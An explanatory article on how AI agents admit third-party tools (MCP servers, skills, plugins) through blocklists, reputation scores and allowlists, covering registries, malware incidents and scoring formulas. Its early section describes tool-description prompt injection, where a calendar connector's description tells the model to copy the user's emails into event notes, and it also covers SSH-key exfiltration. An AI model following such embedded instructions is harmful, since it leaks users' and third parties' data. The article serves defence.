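# Blocklists, reputation scores and allowlists for deciding which third-party tools AI agents may use

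## How agents get outside tools and what there is to decide

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out actions on somebody's behalf, such as reading files, running commands and sending messages. The model can only produce text, so it needs tools to do anything else. The company that makes the agent writes some of these tools, but strangers write many of the others and share them in public catalogues, like phone apps. A third-party agent tool is code, a remote service or written instructions from an outside publisher that an agent can load and use.

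An agent that manages someone's mail can read it, and a tool that the agent loads may end up reading it too, so somebody has to decide which tools the agent may use. They can block tools known to be bad (a blocklist), judge each tool by its track record (a reputation score), or allow only approved tools (an allowlist). All three methods were used in ordinary software security before AI agents existed.

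### Servers, skills and plugins

The Model Context Protocol, or MCP, is an open standard for connecting AI programs to outside tools and data. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, introduced it in November 2024, and the US National Security Agency's guidance *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) treats it as the de facto standard. An MCP server is a program that offers tools to an agent through this protocol. Model Context Protocol's *Understanding MCP servers* lists servers for databases, Slack and calendars among the common examples. A local server runs on the user's machine, while a remote one runs on the publisher's computers and the agent connects to it over the internet. The protocol's documents use the word "tool" for a single function, such as creating a calendar event, and one server may offer several. It usually makes sense to decide what to admit server by server, since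 a user connects a whole server at once.

A skill is a folder of written instructions, often with scripts, that an agent loads to learn a task. According to Agent Skills' *What are skills*, the only required file is a text document with a name, a description and then instructions in ordinary prose, and the standard does not restrict what that prose contains.

A plugin is a bundle of such things. Anthropic defines a plugin for Claude Code, its coding agent, as a directory that can hold skills, MCP servers and "hooks", which are commands that run automatically at set moments, such as after every edit. Users find all these packages in a registry, a public catalogue where publishers list tools. Skill registries are also called hubs, and Claude Code's plugin catalogues are called marketplaces.

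### From publication to use

Suppose an unknown developer writes a calendar connector, an MCP server that lets an agent read a user's appointments and add new ones. She uploads the code to npm, a public store of JavaScript packages, and then submits a listing to the official MCP Registry. Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry* explains that the listing holds only metadata: the server's name, a description, where to fetch the package and how to start it. To claim the name, she must prove that she controls the matching GitHub account or internet domain. This proof stops anyone else from publishing under her name, but it doesn't show what her code does. The registry's maintainers leave code scanning to package stores like npm and to the marketplaces that copy their listings.

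Other registries check tools more closely before listing them. The agent OpenClaw has its own public registry, ClawHub, where users can find and install skills (OpenClaw, *ClawHub*). Koc, Rivera and colleagues (2026) report in *ClawHub Security Signals* that three scanners first examine each skill, and then an automated reviewer issues a verdict based on their findings and the skill's provenance.

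A user finds the connector in a marketplace and clicks to install it. If the server is local, the agent's MCP client (the component that handles the connection) downloads the program and starts it. The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* requires any client with one-click setup to show the user the exact command before running it, mark it as potentially dangerous and wait for approval. According to a proposal to amend the protocol, Visual Studio Code and Cursor, two code editors that can connect to MCP servers, show such dialogs.

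To load the tools, the client then requests a list of the server's functions, and the server returns each one's name, description and expected inputs. According to the Model Context Protocol architecture guide, the agent program combines these with the functions of every other connected server and gives the full list to the model. When the user asks to schedule lunch with a colleague on Thursday, the model picks the event-creating function based on its description, the client sends the call, and the result returns to the model as text. A skill loads in stages. The agent loads only the name and description at startup, reads the full instructions once a task seems to match, and runs the scripts if the instructions call for them.

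A tool can be installed without a person being involved. The NSA warns of agents that call new tools on their own at runtime. The decision to admit a tool may then come in the middle of a task, with nobody watching, and the only check is whatever rule the software applies.

### Code and instructions

A malicious tool can do harm through its code, as any malware can, whether or not an agent is involved. A local MCP server runs with the same privileges as the client that started it, which usually means the user's own. *Security Best Practices* gives the example of a startup command that launches a package and, in the same line, sends the user's private SSH key (a file that gives access to other computers) to an attacker's address. The calendar functions could still work normally. Plugins carry the same risk. Anthropic warns that what a plugin runs, "it runs as you."

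The other channel is the tool's text. A model has to read a function's description to choose it, and *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, points out that this description is free text that the protocol does not validate. The model may follow instructions it finds there. For example, after an innocent line about creating events, the connector's description might tell the model to fetch the user's last ten emails and paste them into the event's notes. The agent would then read the emails, using access that the user granted for good reasons, and send them to the connector as part of a normal call, so the connector would not need access to the mailbox itself.

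A remote server can therefore do serious damage even though it puts no code on the user's machine. A skill is mostly text, so Koc and colleagues place much of the risk in what that text tells a capable agent to do and in whether it matches the bundled scripts. They also note that a skill with broad powers can be legitimate if its publisher documents them properly. A skill that prepares its user for meetings, for example, needs to read the user's mail. A dangerous ability is therefore weak evidence of bad intent, and anyone judging a tool has to compare what it does with its purpose.

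### Three defaults for an unknown tool

Sedgewick, Souppaya and Scarfone (2015), in *Guide to Application Whitelisting*, written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, distinguish a whitelist of authorised items, a blacklist of items already tied to malicious activity, and a graylist of items that nobody has yet established as benign or malicious. (Allowlist and blocklist are the newer words for whitelist and blacklist.) A blocklist and an allowlist can agree completely about the tools that somebody has already examined. Where they part is over the grey ones:

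- A blocklist admits a tool nobody has seen before.
- A reputation system gives it a low or neutral score, since it has little or no history of installs, ratings or past verdicts to draw on. A threshold then turns the score into a yes or a no.
- An allowlist refuses it.

Sedgewick and colleagues treat reputation services as a convenience for unclear cases, handling new or changed files automatically instead of queuing them for a person. They also describe a mode that has no default for unlisted items and asks the user about each one.

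To apply a rule, the software needs some way to recognise a tool. A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file's exact contents, so even a small edit produces a different hash. A publisher makes a digital signature with a secret key, and anyone can use the signature to check that the file came from the holder of that key and that nobody has altered it since. A rule can also list a publisher, either a company or an account, and cover everything it releases. An allowlist of publishers needs far less upkeep than an allowlist of hashes, but it also lets more through. There are fewer options for remote servers, because the user has no copy of the code to hash and, as Shen and colleagues observe, MCP does not require a server to prove its identity cryptographically. The client may therefore have little more than a web address to identify the server by.

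A rule can wrongly flag a harmless tool (a false positive) or wrongly pass a malicious one (a false negative). An allowlist may also turn away a harmless tool because nobody has looked at it yet. That isn't exactly flagging, but the agent still can't use a harmless tool, so it makes sense to count it as a false positive.

The right balance between these errors depends on the stakes. Let *p* be the chance that an unknown tool is malicious, *B* the benefit of admitting it if it is harmless, and *L* the loss if it is malicious. Admitting the tool is worthwhile on average when (1 − *p*)*B* is greater than *pL*, or equivalently when *p* is below *B*/(*B* + *L*). Suppose the calendar connector would save its user $50 worth of time, while a malicious version would cost $50,000 to clean up after. Then the user should admit unknown connectors only if fewer than about one in a thousand are malicious.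 For a hobbyist with little on the machine, who would get the same benefit but lose only $500, the threshold is one in eleven. The first user might therefore sensibly choose an allowlist and the hobbyist a blocklist.

The formula treats gain and loss as though they fell on the same person, but they mostly fall on different people. A false positive deprives the user of a useful tool and an honest developer of an installation, and the developer probably never learns why. When a harmful tool is let through as a false negative, the user loses data or money, the employer may lose whatever the user's passwords give access to, and people whose messages are in the user's mailbox are exposed without having had any say. A company's security team will hear about the breach but may never hear about the hour that a refused tool would have saved, so we should expect it to lean towards refusal. A registry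 that wants a large catalogue has some reason to lean towards approval.

### Who decides, and what admission leaves open

Four parties can apply a rule, and they need not apply the same one.

The registry's operator decides what to list. OpenClaw lets anyone with an old enough GitHub account publish on ClawHub. It runs automated checks on each release, takes reports from users and has moderators who can hide content or ban accounts. The official MCP Registry's maintainers can remove malicious servers by hand. Both registries admit newcomers who pass the checks by default.

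The agent's maker decides which catalogues users see by default. Claude Code adds Anthropic's official marketplace the first time someone starts an interactive session, unless a managed policy blocks it. It does not add the community marketplace automatically, and users can add third-party marketplaces themselves.

An employer can be stricter than either. In Claude Code, an organisation can use managed settings to allowlist or block whole marketplaces. The NSA advises organisations with a code-auditing process to apply its strictest form to MCP servers, list servers in an internal registry, and keep an inventory of everything they deploy.

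That leaves the single user, who often has a consent dialog, a command to read and not much else.

More than one of these decisions can apply to the same tool. An employer's allowlist can draw on a registry that admits nearly everyone, and a tool then has to be accepted by both. But a registry's decisions apply only to tools distributed through it. Claude Code users, for example, can also load a plugin from a folder that a friend sends them, unless their organisation has turned off that kind of loading.

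All of this concerns the admission decision, the choice to let an agent load a tool at all. Separate controls govern what the tool may do afterwards. An agent can ask for approval before each deletion, log every call, and run the tool under confinement, meaning technical limits on the files, data and network addresses that the tool can reach. The Model Context Protocol (2026) specification of July 2026 makes the host, the agent program itself, responsible for enforcing security boundaries. MCP servers can also label their own functions, for instance as read-only, but a March post on the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog stresses that these labels are hints, so a function labelled read-only may still delete files. The same post adds that most clients still treat any installed server as trusted and draw no finer distinctions. For those clients, security depends almost entirely on the admission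 decision.

### A calendar connector published yesterday

If the unknown developer published her connector yesterday, and it has eleven installations and no ratings, nobody else can yet tell whether she is honest.

Under a blocklist, the software checks the connector's name, hash, publisher and web address against the list, finds no match and allows the connector. The user has a working calendar within minutes, but if the developer is a thief, she has the user's access by then too. An entry that would have blocked the connector will be added only after somebody notices and reports what she did.

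Under a reputation system, the connector starts near the bottom or the middle of the scale, though her GitHub account might add a little if it is several years old. If the threshold is below that starting score, agents can use the connector immediately, as they could under a blocklist. Otherwise it has to wait until its score rises, so a false positive delays a harmless tool. The connector earns its history from people who install it, so some people have to install it before it has one. These may be users with a lower threshold, or people who don't check scores.

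An allowlist blocks the calendar connector, however good it is, until someone adds it to the list. An employee can request it, and a reviewer may then read the code and descriptions and add an entry, after a wait that depends on the length of the queue. If that entry is a hash, next week's bug fix will change the connector's hash, and the connector will be an unknown tool again.

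## The case for blocking only known bad tools

People who favour blocklists usually argue first that most tools are harmless. If nearly every calendar connector does what its description promises, a rule that holds back all of them to stop a few will mostly hold back honest developers. Open publishing also brings in tools that nobody would have commissioned. Someone who writes a connector for an obscure accounting program can publish it the same afternoon, and the few firms that use the program can find it. MCP has grown quickly under this arrangement. *The 2026-07-28 Specification* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) puts downloads of MCP's main development kits at close to half a billion a month. On this view, a tool should be allowed unless someone shows that it is malicious.

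Some arithmetic supports this view of the burden of proof. Suppose a registry holds 10,000 tools, 50 of them malicious. A scanner that catches all 50 and wrongly flags only 1% of the rest will flag about 150 tools, about 100 of them harmless. Somebody then has to separate the harmless tools from the malicious ones. Zack Newman, an engineer who worked on a study of malware scanners for PyPI, the main public store of Python packages, told Dark Reading that the people who do this work there are "volunteers with countless other responsibilities".

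### The official MCP Registry

The official MCP Registry comes closest to putting this position into practice. It launched as an open catalogue that leaves selection to "sub-registries", which copy the central data and apply their own criteria (Model Context Protocol, 2025). A sub-registry might be a code editor's marketplace or a bank's private catalogue. Under Model Context Protocol's *Moderation Policy*, the maintainers remove illegal content, malware, spam and servers that don't work at all, but keep buggy servers, duplicates, adult content and servers with security vulnerabilities.

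The registry is stricter about names, which it ties to proof of ownership. Model Context Protocol requires a GitHub user's server names to begin with io.github and her username, as in io.github.alice/weather-server, and a domain owner's to begin with the domain in reverse, as in com.example. For a server on npm, the registry also checks that the package's description file contains the matching server name, according to Model Context Protocol's *Package Types*. This stops a stranger from listing someone else's package as her own. It also helps with blocking, because every listing can be traced to an account or domain that somebody can report.

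Anyone can report a server by opening an issue on the project's GitHub page. If the maintainers agree, they set the server's status to "deleted" but normally leave its metadata readable, so that sub-registries can see the change and drop the server too. A publisher who objects can open an issue arguing that the server doesn't meet the criteria for removal.

The maintainers do not present this as enough protection for the person installing a tool. In their policy, they tell users to assume "minimal-to-no moderation", and the policy still carries a notice that the registry is in preview and its data may be reset. They argue that a shared base should be open, and that stricter choices belong to people who know what their own users need. This division of labour seems reasonable to me, but it only works if somebody downstream makes those choices, and a user who installs straight from the registry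 gets only the moderation the registry itself provides.

The claim that most tools are harmless also needs a number. VirusTotal, a service that runs files through dozens of antivirus engines, analysed a little over 3,000 OpenClaw skills in early 2026. *From Automation to Infection* (VirusTotal, 2026) traces 314 malicious skills to a single ClawHub account, hightower6eu. Most skills may well be harmless, but those 314 are about a tenth of the total. That is too many for the hobbyist in the earlier example, who should refuse unknown tools once more than one in eleven are malicious. With a blocklist, however, the relevant figure is the chance that a tool *not on the list* is malicious, and one entry for that account would have blocked all 314.

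### From a report to a removal

Most of the systems for blocking MCP servers were developed for ordinary software packages. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) runs a public list of malicious packages. OpenSSF said at the time that it started the list because package registries often deleted malware without leaving a public record. The list contains more than 238,000 reports, according to OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2026).

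A blocklist entry begins with a report, which a researcher can submit by hand or a company can send automatically from its detectors. Lists differ in how they confirm these reports. The MCP Registry's maintainers decide on removals themselves, whereas OpenSSF offers to accept reports automatically from sources that regularly produce good detections with few false positives, relying more on the source's record than on a check of each report.

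The entry for postmark-mcp, an npm package that began copying its users' emails to an outsider, is short enough to go through in full. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025) shows it as it appears in OSV.dev, a public database that carries the OpenSSF list:

- The identifier is MAL-2025-47604. The prefix marks malware, as "CVE" marks an ordinary vulnerability, and the year and a serial number follow.
- The publication time is 04:14 UTC on 26 September 2025. A separate import time shows that the shared list picked up the report about a minute later.
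- The source is Google's open-source security team. A hash beside its name identifies the team's report, not the package, so nobody can use it to recognise the file.
- The details are one sentence: the package turned malicious in version 1.0.16 and leaks email through BCC, the hidden-copy field.
- The affected package is "postmark-mcp" in the npm ecosystem, and the affected range starts at 1.0.16 with no end. Earlier versions do not match, and every later one does.

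Newer entries can hold more. The one for a fake database connector, OSV's *MAL-2026-5481*, also has the file's name and its hashes.

The warning then has to reach the software that will act on it. GitHub's *How we took malware advisories beyond npm* describes how GitHub imports the list into its own advisory database. The importer rejects badly formed records and publishes the rest without human review, because a delay of several days would help the attacker. To limit the damage from a bad feed, the importer stops completely if one run brings in more entries than a set limit, and staff can undo a whole batch at once. The MCP Registry has no comparable way to push a warning out. During its design, an engineer from another package store pointed out in *Data replication model, and fast takedown of nasty servers* that downstream catalogues would have to keep checking the registry for changes.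 The "deleted" status makes removals clearer, but a catalogue that checks once a day can still offer a removed server until the next check.

Matching a package against a blocklist is the simple part. A program sends the package's name, ecosystem and version to OSV.dev and gets back any entries that apply. *Detecting Malicious Packages using the OSV API* (Douglas, 2026) shows how a team can run this check on every proposed change to its code and fail any change that brings in a listed package. Douglas tested a scanner on a harmless dummy package named "reuests", a listed misspelling of the popular "requests" library. The lookup goes by name, so the dummy's harmless contents made no difference.

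Dependabot, GitHub's service for watching a project's dependencies, checks installed packages against both old and new entries and alerts the owner to any match. Owners have to turn these alerts on, and someone still has to delete the package. The alerts cover eight package ecosystems, none of which is a skill registry. Dependabot can therefore cover an MCP server distributed through npm, but a remote server with no package, or a skill from ClawHub, needs another list.

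### Checking inside the agent

A blocklist can also sit inside the agent. VirusTotal (2026) presented two plugins that do this, one each for the agents OpenClaw and Hermes. They are community projects rather than official VirusTotal releases.

The Hermes plugin looks up the hash of each file the agent writes and adds VirusTotal's verdict to the text the model reads before its next step. By default this only informs the model, but the user can switch on hard blocking for exact hashes that VirusTotal has already flagged. The OpenClaw plugin is stricter. ClawHub's *VT Sentinel* gives quarantine as the default response to a detected threat. Unlike with other files, the plugin looks up the hash of a skill's instruction file without uploading the text, which may be private, so a malicious skill that nobody has submitted before will come back as unknown.

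If the Hermes plugin can't reach VirusTotal, the agent carries on. Engineers call this failing open, which means that an action goes ahead when a check can't finish. Hermes's prompts for dangerous commands fail closed, so an unfinished check stops the action. According to Hermes Agent, the agent doesn't run the command if the user doesn't answer within a set time, which is 60 seconds by default.

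Failing open fits the reasoning behind a blocklist, which admits any tool not known to be bad, because every tool looks unlisted when the list can't be reached. It also keeps the agent useful. VirusTotal allows each agent 60 lookups a minute and 1,000 a day, so a busy agent that failed closed could reach the daily limit by midday and stop working until midnight. But failing open also lets an attacker disable the check by breaking the connection. VirusTotal warns in the same document that unknown results, errors and zero detections "do not establish safety". Its instructions to agents are stricter than the Hermes plugin's default and require a successful check before any tool call that involves outside files. However, these instructions work only if the model obeys them, unlike a hard block in the software.

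### What a list can name

How much trouble a blocklist gives an attacker depends on what it lists. Security analyst David Bianco's *The Pyramid of Pain* (2013) ranks the possible entries by how hard they are for an attacker to get around. File hashes and internet addresses are near the bottom, followed by domain names, traces that an attack leaves on a network or machine, the attacker's tools and, at the top, the attacker's methods. Bianco wrote it after a security company published a report on a hacking group and he noticed that defenders were blocking the group's domain names but neglecting what they could learn from the report about its tools.

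Bianco was writing about intrusions into company networks, so package names and publisher accounts do not appear in his ranking. They fit in fairly naturally:

| What the entry names | What it blocks | What the attacker must change |
|---|---|---|
| File hash | One exact file | A single bit of the file |
| Package or server name | Every listed version under that name | The name, with a new listing |
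| Internet address or domain | Connections to that place | An address takes almost no effort; a domain needs registering and hosting |
| Publisher account | Everything from that account | The account, which on ClawHub must have reached a minimum age |
| Behaviour pattern | Any tool that works the same way | The method of attack |

Attackers can easily replace a blocked name with a new one. On 9 June 2026 OSV.dev published entries about a minute apart for two npm packages, mcp-server-postgres and mcp-server-supabase. OSV's *MAL-2026-5481* (2026) and OSV's *MAL-2026-5485* (2026) describe nearly the same attack, in which a package imitates the name of an official MCP server and runs a script on installation that collects details of the user's machine. Blocking the first name would not have stopped the second package, but a rule against the shared behaviour could have caught both.

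Behaviour rules can also block legitimate tools. All 314 of hightower6eu's skills included instructions to download and run a program from an untrusted source, so a rule against that would have stopped every one. But setting up many legitimate tools also involves downloading something, so someone has to judge which sources to trust. That work is closer to review than to looking up a name on a list. Broader entries therefore make a blocklist harder to evade, but they also remove some of the precision that makes it attractive.

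### False alarms, recalls and shared warnings

Precision is the advantage of blocklists that critics most readily grant. Two different files almost never have the same hash, which is why Bianco calls hashes the most accurate indicator. A blocklist that matches exact hashes will therefore hardly ever block the wrong file by accident. False positives arise when somebody lists a harmless tool.

This happened on a large scale in May 2026. Gooding's *OSV Withdraws 157 Malware Reports After Automated False Positives* describes how Amazon's automated scanner flagged well-known packages as malware, including FastAPI, a popular Python framework for building web services. daily.dev adds that numerous MCP servers were also on the list and that no person had validated the reports. The evidence against FastAPI was thin. OSV's *MAL-2026-4750* (2026) records that a new release had added an optional dependency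 called "fastar", which the documentation did not mention and whose name the scanner treated as an imitation. The report was added to the shared list early on 26 May and withdrawn about seven hours later. The scanner was new to Python packages. In a tally from 13 May, AWS counted 188,538 detections on npm and only 12 on PyPI, all from that same week.

The list held more than 238,000 reports by October, so 157 mistakes come to about one in 1,500. That is a very good rate compared with an allowlist, which blocks every harmless tool that nobody has examined. But the count treats a mistake about FastAPI, which can break a great many builds, the same as one about a package with no users. The mistakes also forced maintainers to show that their projects were clean. I think near-zero false positives is a fair claim for a list whose entries a person has confirmed. The claim is weaker for a list that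 publishes automated reports without human review, though its warnings come out sooner.

Recall is cheap because a single entry reaches every copy that a client checks, including copies installed months earlier. Users do not have to re-examine their other tools. The entry can't undo the harm, however. GitHub's standard wording for malware, which appears in OSV's *MAL-2026-5187*, tells owners to treat the whole computer as compromised and replace every password and key from a different machine, since deleting the package may leave other malware behind. (That entry was itself a false positive, so anyone who followed it did all this for nothing.)

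A blocklist also lets people learn from problems that others have had with a tool. Snyk, a security company with its own database, listed postmark-mcp on the same day as OSV.dev, and Snyk's *Malicious Package Affecting postmark-mcp package* (2025) credits Idan Dardikman with the report. Anyone who checked either list after that could benefit from his work. An allowlist gives outsiders much less information, because a tool may be missing from it either because a reviewer found malware or because nobody has looked. A company that admits only approved tools therefore still has a use for other people's blocklists, at least to find out when a tool it approved has turned bad.

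## The case for judging tools by reputation

Neither a blocklist nor an allowlist has information about a tool that nobody has examined. People who favour reputation systems argue that some evidence is still available. The publisher's account has a history, the tool's host serves other files, and a few people may already have installed the tool without trouble. This evidence doesn't show what the tool does, but if malicious tools tend to come from new accounts and little-used hosts, a score that takes this into account will be right more often than a rule that treats all unknown tools alike.

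Rajab, Ballard and colleagues at Google (2013) make the case for scoring browser downloads by reputation in *CAMP*. Attackers change their files and web addresses faster than a blocklist can be updated, and harmless programs are too numerous and varied for an allowlist to cover. A reputation score can help judge files that are on neither list, without replacing either one. The same reasoning seems to fit agent tools, which anyone can publish in an afternoon, but the evidence that reputation scoring works comes mostly from ordinary malware.

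### Scoring a file by the machines that hold it

The antivirus company Symantec put a system called Polonium into service in August 2010. Chau, Nachenberg and colleagues (2011), in *Polonium*, start from the idea that a program found mostly on well-kept computers is probably harmless, and one found mostly on badly kept computers probably isn't. Tens of millions of customers had agreed to report which programs they had. From three years of these reports the researchers built a graph of about 48 million machines and 903 million files, with 37 billion links, each recording that a particular machine held a particular file. The calculation then runs in rounds:

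1. Every machine starts with a score from a formula that Symantec keeps to itself. A file that analysts have already labelled starts at 0.99 if it is good and 0.01 if it is bad. An unlabelled file starts higher the more machines hold it.
2. Each machine nudges the score of every file it holds. The nudge is tiny: a file on a wholly trusted machine has a 0.501 chance of being good on that evidence alone, where 0.5 would mean no evidence at all. It takes about 170 such machines to double the odds that a file is good, so no single machine can settle the matter.
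3. The new file scores go back into the formula for the machines, and the next round begins.

The researchers held back a tenth of the labelled files for testing and set the threshold so that the system wrongly flagged 1% of the good ones. It caught 84.9% of the malware after one round and 87.1% after seven. Symantec's analysts also labelled a sample of files that customers were encountering at the time, and found that Polonium raised the detection rate of the company's other methods by ten percentage points.

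The 87.1% detection rate applies only to files found on four or more machines. For files on two or three, the rate fell to 48%, which Chau and colleagues call too low for practical use. About 850 million of the 903 million files appeared on only one machine, so the 87.1% rate covers fewer than 6% of distinct files. Those are the files that most people run, and protecting them is valuable. But a brand-new file is on hardly any machines, and the researchers suggest labeling files with fewer than about five reports "unknown".

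### Scoring a download by where it came from

CAMP, which Google built into its Chrome browser, can provide some evidence about whether a file is safe the first time it appears, because it looks at where the file came from. Chrome first checks the address against a blocklist of known malware sites. It then checks the site and the file's signer against an allowlist limited to sites and signers whose files Google has watched for at least 90 days without seeing a sign of malice. About 70% of downloads need no further checks. For the rest, Chrome sends Google a description of the download, including its web address, the server's IP address, the file's hash and any signature, but not the file itself.

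For each of these features, Google's server counts how many downloads it has appeared in and how many of those were malicious. If ten downloads came from one internet address and six were malicious, the entry for that address is 6 out of 10. Simple rules use these counts to classify a download, for example by flagging it when its address has served enough files and a large enough share of them were malicious. The engineers preferred such rules to a more complex statistical model so that a person could work out why a false alarm had happened.

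About 200 million people used CAMP during its trial from February to July 2012, and it handled eight to ten million requests a day. Rajab and colleagues report that in June it caught about 70% of malicious downloads. It wrongly flagged between 1% and 2% of the harmless downloads that reached the server, or about 0.6% when those that Chrome judged on its own are included. They also report an overall accuracy of 98.6%, but most requests were for harmless files, so a system that never warned anyone would have scored well too.

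If the 1% error rate held for all requests, about 90,000 of the 200,000 to 300,000 downloads that CAMP flagged each day would have been harmless. The true number was probably lower, because Google measured these errors against its own malware analyser, which was built to avoid false alarms and therefore missed some malware. Some of the warnings counted as errors were therefore correct.

For about two weeks in February 2012, criminals spread a fake antivirus program through more than 13,000 web addresses. Half of the addresses lasted less than seven minutes, and the file changed about every ten minutes. When Google's engineers submitted one sample to VirusTotal, only one of 40 antivirus engines recognised it. A blocklist would have needed a new entry every few minutes. CAMP had no reputation data on the first files either, but it rated them "unknown", and that was enough for Chrome to warn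 the user.

### Files that hardly anyone has seen

That warning worked because CAMP treats a lack of history as a bad sign. How bad depends on the kind of file. Li, Roundy and colleagues studied programs on 100 million computers for *Large-Scale Identification of Malicious Singleton Files* and found that 94% of the files appeared on only one machine. Harmless files outnumbered malicious ones by 80 to 1 in this group, so a rule that flagged every one-off file would raise 80 false alarms for each piece of malware.

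Google found nearly the opposite. Of the sites whose files CAMP labelled unknown, 74% had disappeared from its traffic by the next day, which is consistent with criminals abandoning them. Engineers checked the busiest of the sites that their analyser later cleared, and almost all were serving dangerous downloads. Google's and Li's findings are compatible, because CAMP labels a file unknown only when it is new to CAMP, has no trusted signature and comes from an unpopular site. Many of Li's files probably never came from a website, since installers often generate a slightly different file on each machine. Rarity alone is therefore weak evidence, but it becomes much stronger when combined with other facts. Skills may well resemble Li's files, since they are mostly text that users can edit, and every edit makes a copy with a new hash.

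Microsoft Defender SmartScreen, which checks downloads on Windows, still works on the same principle. According to Microsoft's *SmartScreen app reputation demonstration*, a program with a good reputation runs without interruption, known malware is blocked, and an unknown program triggers a warning. SmartScreen checks the records of both the exact file and the certificate that signed it. Microsoft gives no exact threshold for a new file but tells developers to expect several weeks and hundreds of clean installs before the warning stops. An unsigned program has to build its reputation again with each new version, while a signed one can benefit from its publisher's earlier releases. A certificate used to sign malware loses its good reputation, according to *Best Practices for SmartScreen AppRep* (2024).

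A warning about an unknown tool works when a person can check the publisher's name and click "Run anyway". The operator of an unattended agent must decide in advance whether to allow unknown tools. For tools with no history, this is the same as choosing between a blocklist, which would allow them, and an allowlist, which would block them. A reputation score can improve on these lists only for tools that have a track record.

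### Turning a record into a number

The simplest way to score a record comes from online commerce. Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, wanted to combine the feedback that buyers leave about sellers. If *g* is the number of good outcomes and *b* the number of bad ones, the expected trustworthiness is

(*g* + 1) / (*g* + *b* + 2).

The extra 1 and 2 reflect the starting assumption that every level of reliability, from always bad to always good, is equally likely. A new tool therefore scores 1/2, or 0.5. A tool with seven good outcomes and one bad one scores 8/10, or 0.8. A tool with 15 clean releases and no bad ones scores 16/17, or about 0.94.

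That leaves a one in 17 chance that the next release is bad. The user in the earlier example who stood to lose $50,000 should accept a chance of only about one in a thousand, which under this formula would require about a thousand clean releases. The hobbyist would be satisfied after ten. The formula is so strict because it starts from even odds that a new tool is bad, and few registries are that dangerous. An operator who believes that a tenth of new tools are bad could start the count at nine good outcomes and one bad. A new tool would then score 0.9, and one with 15 clean releases would score 0.96.

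Whatever the starting point, the formula's main assumption is that the next release comes from the same source as the earlier ones, with the same unknown chance of being bad. This is reasonable for accidental faults, since a careless developer will probably stay careless, but much less reasonable for malice, since a publisher can behave well until there is something worth stealing. For example, postmark-mcp had a run of clean versions before a malicious one. The formula would also count a developer's fifteen clean releases in favour of a stranger who had just bought the account.

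To account for changes in behaviour, Jøsang and Ismail added a "forgetting factor" that gives old feedback less weight. Suppose each outcome counts for nine-tenths as much as the one after it. Fifteen clean releases then score 0.90, and a single bad one lowers the score to 0.80, whereas the plain formula would give 0.89. The score reacts faster, but only after somebody notices the bad release and reports it. Jøsang and Ismail also proposed giving more weight to raters with good reputations and to feedback about expensive transactions, so that a seller couldn't build a good reputation through small sales.

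### What agent registries show now

Agent registries already collect much of the data needed for a reputation score. Each ClawHub listing includes an owner, a version history, counts of downloads, installs and stars, and a scan status (OpenClaw's *How ClawHub Works*). A program that queries the registry can sort skills by any of these counts or by installs over the past seven days, and can exclude skills that scanners found suspicious. OpenClaw also requires publishers to have a GitHub account at least 14 days old.

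OpenClaw's *Security Audits* separates two judgments that a single score would combine. The audit status runs from "Pass" through "Review" and "Warn" to "Malicious", and the risk level describes how much damage a release could do with the access it requests. A skill that publishes posts to a user's account might show "Review" and medium risk even if nobody suspects it is malicious. The document lists downloads and stars among the signals to check before installing, but gives no rule for weighing them against the audit.

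Such a rule would be hard to write, because the counts can conflict badly. ClawHub's listing for one skill, a guide to writing skills that pass its scanner, showed 488 downloads and no stars, with one installation ever and none current. Two scanners had rated it benign. The skill looks modestly popular by downloads, but the installation count suggests almost nobody has tried it. Neither number is an outcome in Jøsang and Ismail's sense, because neither shows whether the tool behaved well. If the tool stole from a user who didn't notice, the counts would look the same as if the user were satisfied.

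Catalogues of MCP servers offer a similar mixture. A Hugging Face dataset of listings from one catalogue, Smithery, gives each server's creation date, security record and use count (from zero to 418,000) as of May 2025. Another catalogue, Glama, adds tool-quality scores, a history of changes and the time of the last scan, according to QVeris, which sells a service for routing agents to tools. Archestra's *MCP Catalog & Trust Score* gives each of 879 servers a single score, but the score measures how well the server is built, so a carefully built malicious server could score well.

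### Proposed trust scores

*Securing GenAI Multi-Agent Systems Against Tool Squatting* (Narajala, Huang and Habler, 2025) describes a company registry that gives every tool a score, for instance from 0 to 100, for use in deciding which tools to admit. The score depends on how current the tool's version is, whether its dependencies have known vulnerabilities and how severe they are, how promptly its vendor has fixed past problems, and whether anyone seems to be exploiting the tool. A policy can set a minimum score, and agents can filter their searches by score.

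These are signs of good upkeep, and a malicious tool with fresh code and few dependencies could have all of them. Narajala and colleagues require an administrator to register every tool before any agent can see it, so they don't rely on the score to stop such a tool. Their proposal is in effect an allowlist with a score that ranks the tools on it. They left the score's weights and exact calculation to future work.

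*Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) supplies that missing arithmetic for skills. It rates four things from 0 to 1 and adds them up with these default weights:

| Signal | Weight | What earns a full mark |
|---|---|---|
| Provenance | 0.3 | A signed release from a verified organisation, with a build that others can reproduce |
| Behaviour | 0.3 | No findings from an automated analysis |
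| Community | 0.2 | Wide use over a long time with no reported issues |
| History | 0.2 | No past security incidents |

A skill's total is then multiplied by the score of the weakest skill it depends on, so a skill at 0.8 that depends on another at 0.5 ends up at 0.4. The result determines which of four levels the skill gets: "unsigned" below 0.25, "signed" from 0.25, "community verified" from 0.5 and "formally verified" from 0.75.

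The weights let new tools score highly without a track record. Suppose the calendar connector is a skill that an anonymous developer published yesterday. It earns nothing for provenance or community. If the analysis finds nothing wrong, it earns 0.3 for behaviour, and if an empty record counts as a clean one, it earns another 0.2 for history. The total of 0.5 makes it "community verified" before any community has seen it. With full marks for provenance, it would reach 0.8 and be "formally verified" on its first day. A skill built to steal data could get the same score if it came from a properly registered company and the analysis missed the theft. Letting scans and signatures outweigh experience helps new tools gain trust, but it gives up much of what makes a reputation informative.

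In this scheme, a skill's score halves about every 69 days unless its publisher releases an update, on the grounds that neglected software gathers unpatched vulnerabilities. Without updates, even a skill with a perfect score would drop out of the top level after 29 days and out of "community verified" after 70. The publisher of a small, finished skill would have to keep releasing new versions to keep it eligible, although each new version is also an opportunity to add something malicious.

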